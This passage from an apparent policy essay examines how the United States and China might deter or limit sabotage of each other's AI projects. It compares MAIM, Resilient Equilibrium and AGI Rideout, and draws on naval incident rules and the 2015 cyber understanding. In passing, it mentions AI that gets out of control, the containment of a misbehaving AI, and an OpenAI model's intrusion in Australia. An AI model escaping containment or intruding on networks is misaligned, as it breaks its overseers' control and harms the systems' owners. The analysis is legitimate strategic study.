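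The biggest difference between Iran's case and a contest between the United States and China is that Iran had no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran once they had lost patience and its allies had been beaten, whereas an attack on Chinese datacenters would risk a nuclear reply. That risk might keep a campaign of AI sabotage covert for much longer, but it might also leave a frightened government with no acceptable next step if covert methods failed. China and the United States could also each damage the other's AI industry, while Iran could not sabotage its enemies' nuclear programs in return.

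The threshold was also easier to judge in Iran. Until 2021, inspectors could report how many centrifuges were spinning, how much uranium Iran had, and how pure it was. No comparable figures exist for progress toward superintelligence. And because the attackers in Iran meant to stop a weapons program, their campaign is evidence about what enforcement can lead to, but little evidence about whether a trusted deterrent would make states feel free to commit other kinds of sabotage.

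### Rules for dangerous encounters

American and Soviet sailors used to harass each other at sea. Captains steered across each other's bows, aimed guns at passing ships and sent aircraft low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed just after flying low past the carrier Essex.

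Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to stay clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks and to signal before dangerous maneuvers. Officers from both sides met privately every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became much rarer, but in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement probably lasted in part because it did not limit the size of either navy or forbid spying, which both sides wanted to continue.

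Safer encounters might have encouraged the navies to shadow each other more, by Schelling and Halperin's logic. But the Soviet navy was expanding across the world's oceans in those years anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement had that effect.

The United States and China adopted similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, with less success. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to fall 2023, more than in the previous decade. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, so it has less reason than the Soviet navy had to make encounters safe. An agreement on AI sabotage would face the same problem if one country did most of the spying and the other wanted it to stop.

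The closest precedent for limiting AI theft is the understanding that President Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each side promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, even though the United States had just discovered that hackers whom officials linked to China had taken the personnel records of some 20 million people from a government agency.

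The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks, but most of the decline came before the agreement. FireEye credited Chinese military reforms and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in 2014. Washington had also been preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. In the simple model of provocation, these American measures raised c, the harm done by ordinary retaliation. By late 2018, with the two countries in a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have reduced theft for two or three years, or it may only have formalized a reduction already under way.

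The 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi would be hard to apply to AI. It distinguishes stealing for companies from spying for the state, and one copy of a leading model's weights can serve both purposes. Rules about methods and targets might work better, because a victim could check for violations without knowing what the attacker intended. For example, states could agree not to use malware that spreads by itself, or not to attack power plants that also supply cities.

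Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that in September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's summary of the presidents' meeting referred more generally to continued talks about AI. The arrangements don't require either country to slow down and include no verification or enforcement, so Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

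Such a channel would be most useful after an incident like the OpenAI model's intrusion in Australia, when the country responsible wants to explain itself quickly, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

### Ladders or resilience

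Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would exchange promises with China not to attack, protect its own AI industry, and show restraint in how it used new AI abilities. It would also learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, get better at tracing attacks, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Finally, it would prepare the rest of society to keep functioning during disruptions.

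Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He sees the promises as a base for further agreements, perhaps starting with shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon. He expects most of the trouble on the way to superintelligence to come from separate incidents, some caused by criminals and some by AI that gets out of control. Sabotaging China's datacenters would do nothing about most of these incidents, whereas better protection for hospitals and power grids would help regardless of the cause.

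Frelinger and Mueller propose a related strategy called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. Under their proposal, the United States would make its AI industry harder to damage and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever was ahead in the race. The strategy is meant to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

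| Proposal | What governments would do | How it might prevent escalation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Leave AI projects open to inspection and sabotage, and agree on a ladder | Mild acts serve as warnings, so severe ones are unnecessary | Victims may miss or misread the warnings |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Promise not to attack, watch each other closely and protect society | Neither side fears sudden defeat | Hidden, scattered projects are hard to watch |
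| AGI Rideout | Protect the AI industry and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons | An attack gains little, and a rival's lead is survivable | A rival may see the protection as preparation for a bid |
| Rules for encounters | Ban the most dangerous methods and report incidents | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings | Secret operations are hard to police |

Two of Mazarr's aims in Resilient Equilibrium conflict. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but he also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry. If both countries did this, each would know less about the other's AI and would depend heavily on promises it couldn't check.

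The proposals also differ in how they would affect small attacks. Resilience reduces what a thief or saboteur can gain, so it should discourage small attacks as well as large ones. A clear escalation ladder, an incident channel or a promise never to attack datacenters makes a small attack less likely to escalate, and the paradox predicts more small attacks when escalation is less likely. Governments could offset this by using prosecutions and sanctions to discourage theft, as Washington did before the 2015 understanding with China.

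### The conflict between security and deterrence

MAIM depends on a rival's ability to get into an AI company's network, so better security would reduce theft but also weaken the threat.

Suppose a rival would detect 90 percent of bids for superintelligence and could stop 70 percent of those it detected. A bid would then have a 63 percent chance of failing. Now suppose better security cuts ordinary thefts from ten a year to two, but also lowers the rival's chance of detecting a bid to 50 percent and its chance of stopping a detected one to 30 percent. The chance of failure falls to 15 percent. By Alexander George's formula, the rival's threat would deter a bid in the first case if the losses from failure came to a little over half the benefit of superintelligence. In the second case, they would have to be almost six times the benefit.

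Better security could also remove the middle rungs of the escalation ladder. A frightened rival that could no longer hack into a datacenter would have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja describe an extreme case when they warn that Russia might turn to preventive war.

But it would be strange to keep security poor on purpose, because a flaw that lets in Chinese intelligence may also let in a criminal gang with a good AI agent. Strong security may also help contain a misbehaving AI. Few company executives would agree to leave their most valuable property exposed for the sake of strategic stability.

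Some measures would stop theft without doing much to prevent sabotage. Limiting how fast data can leave a datacenter slows the theft of a model's weights, but a saboteur may need to change only a few lines of code. A government could therefore protect the weights closely while leaving the building above ground and its power supply unprotected. This would reduce theft while leaving its rival some ability to disrupt the project, though the rival would still need another way to find out what the project was for.

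Inspections are the most obvious way to try to limit escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted datacenter inspections, and describe early research on such methods as promising. A rival that trusted the inspectors would have less need to break in, and the datacenter's owner could improve its security without causing alarm.

Inspections meant to reassure a rival may also give it information that would help it attack. In the 1990s the United States used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence, including intercepted Iraqi communications. Iran accused international inspectors of passing information to its enemies, and it stopped cooperating with them after the 2025 strikes. A country that expected its datacenters to be the first targets in a war would be just as reluctant to show inspectors where the power lines and cooling pumps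 were.
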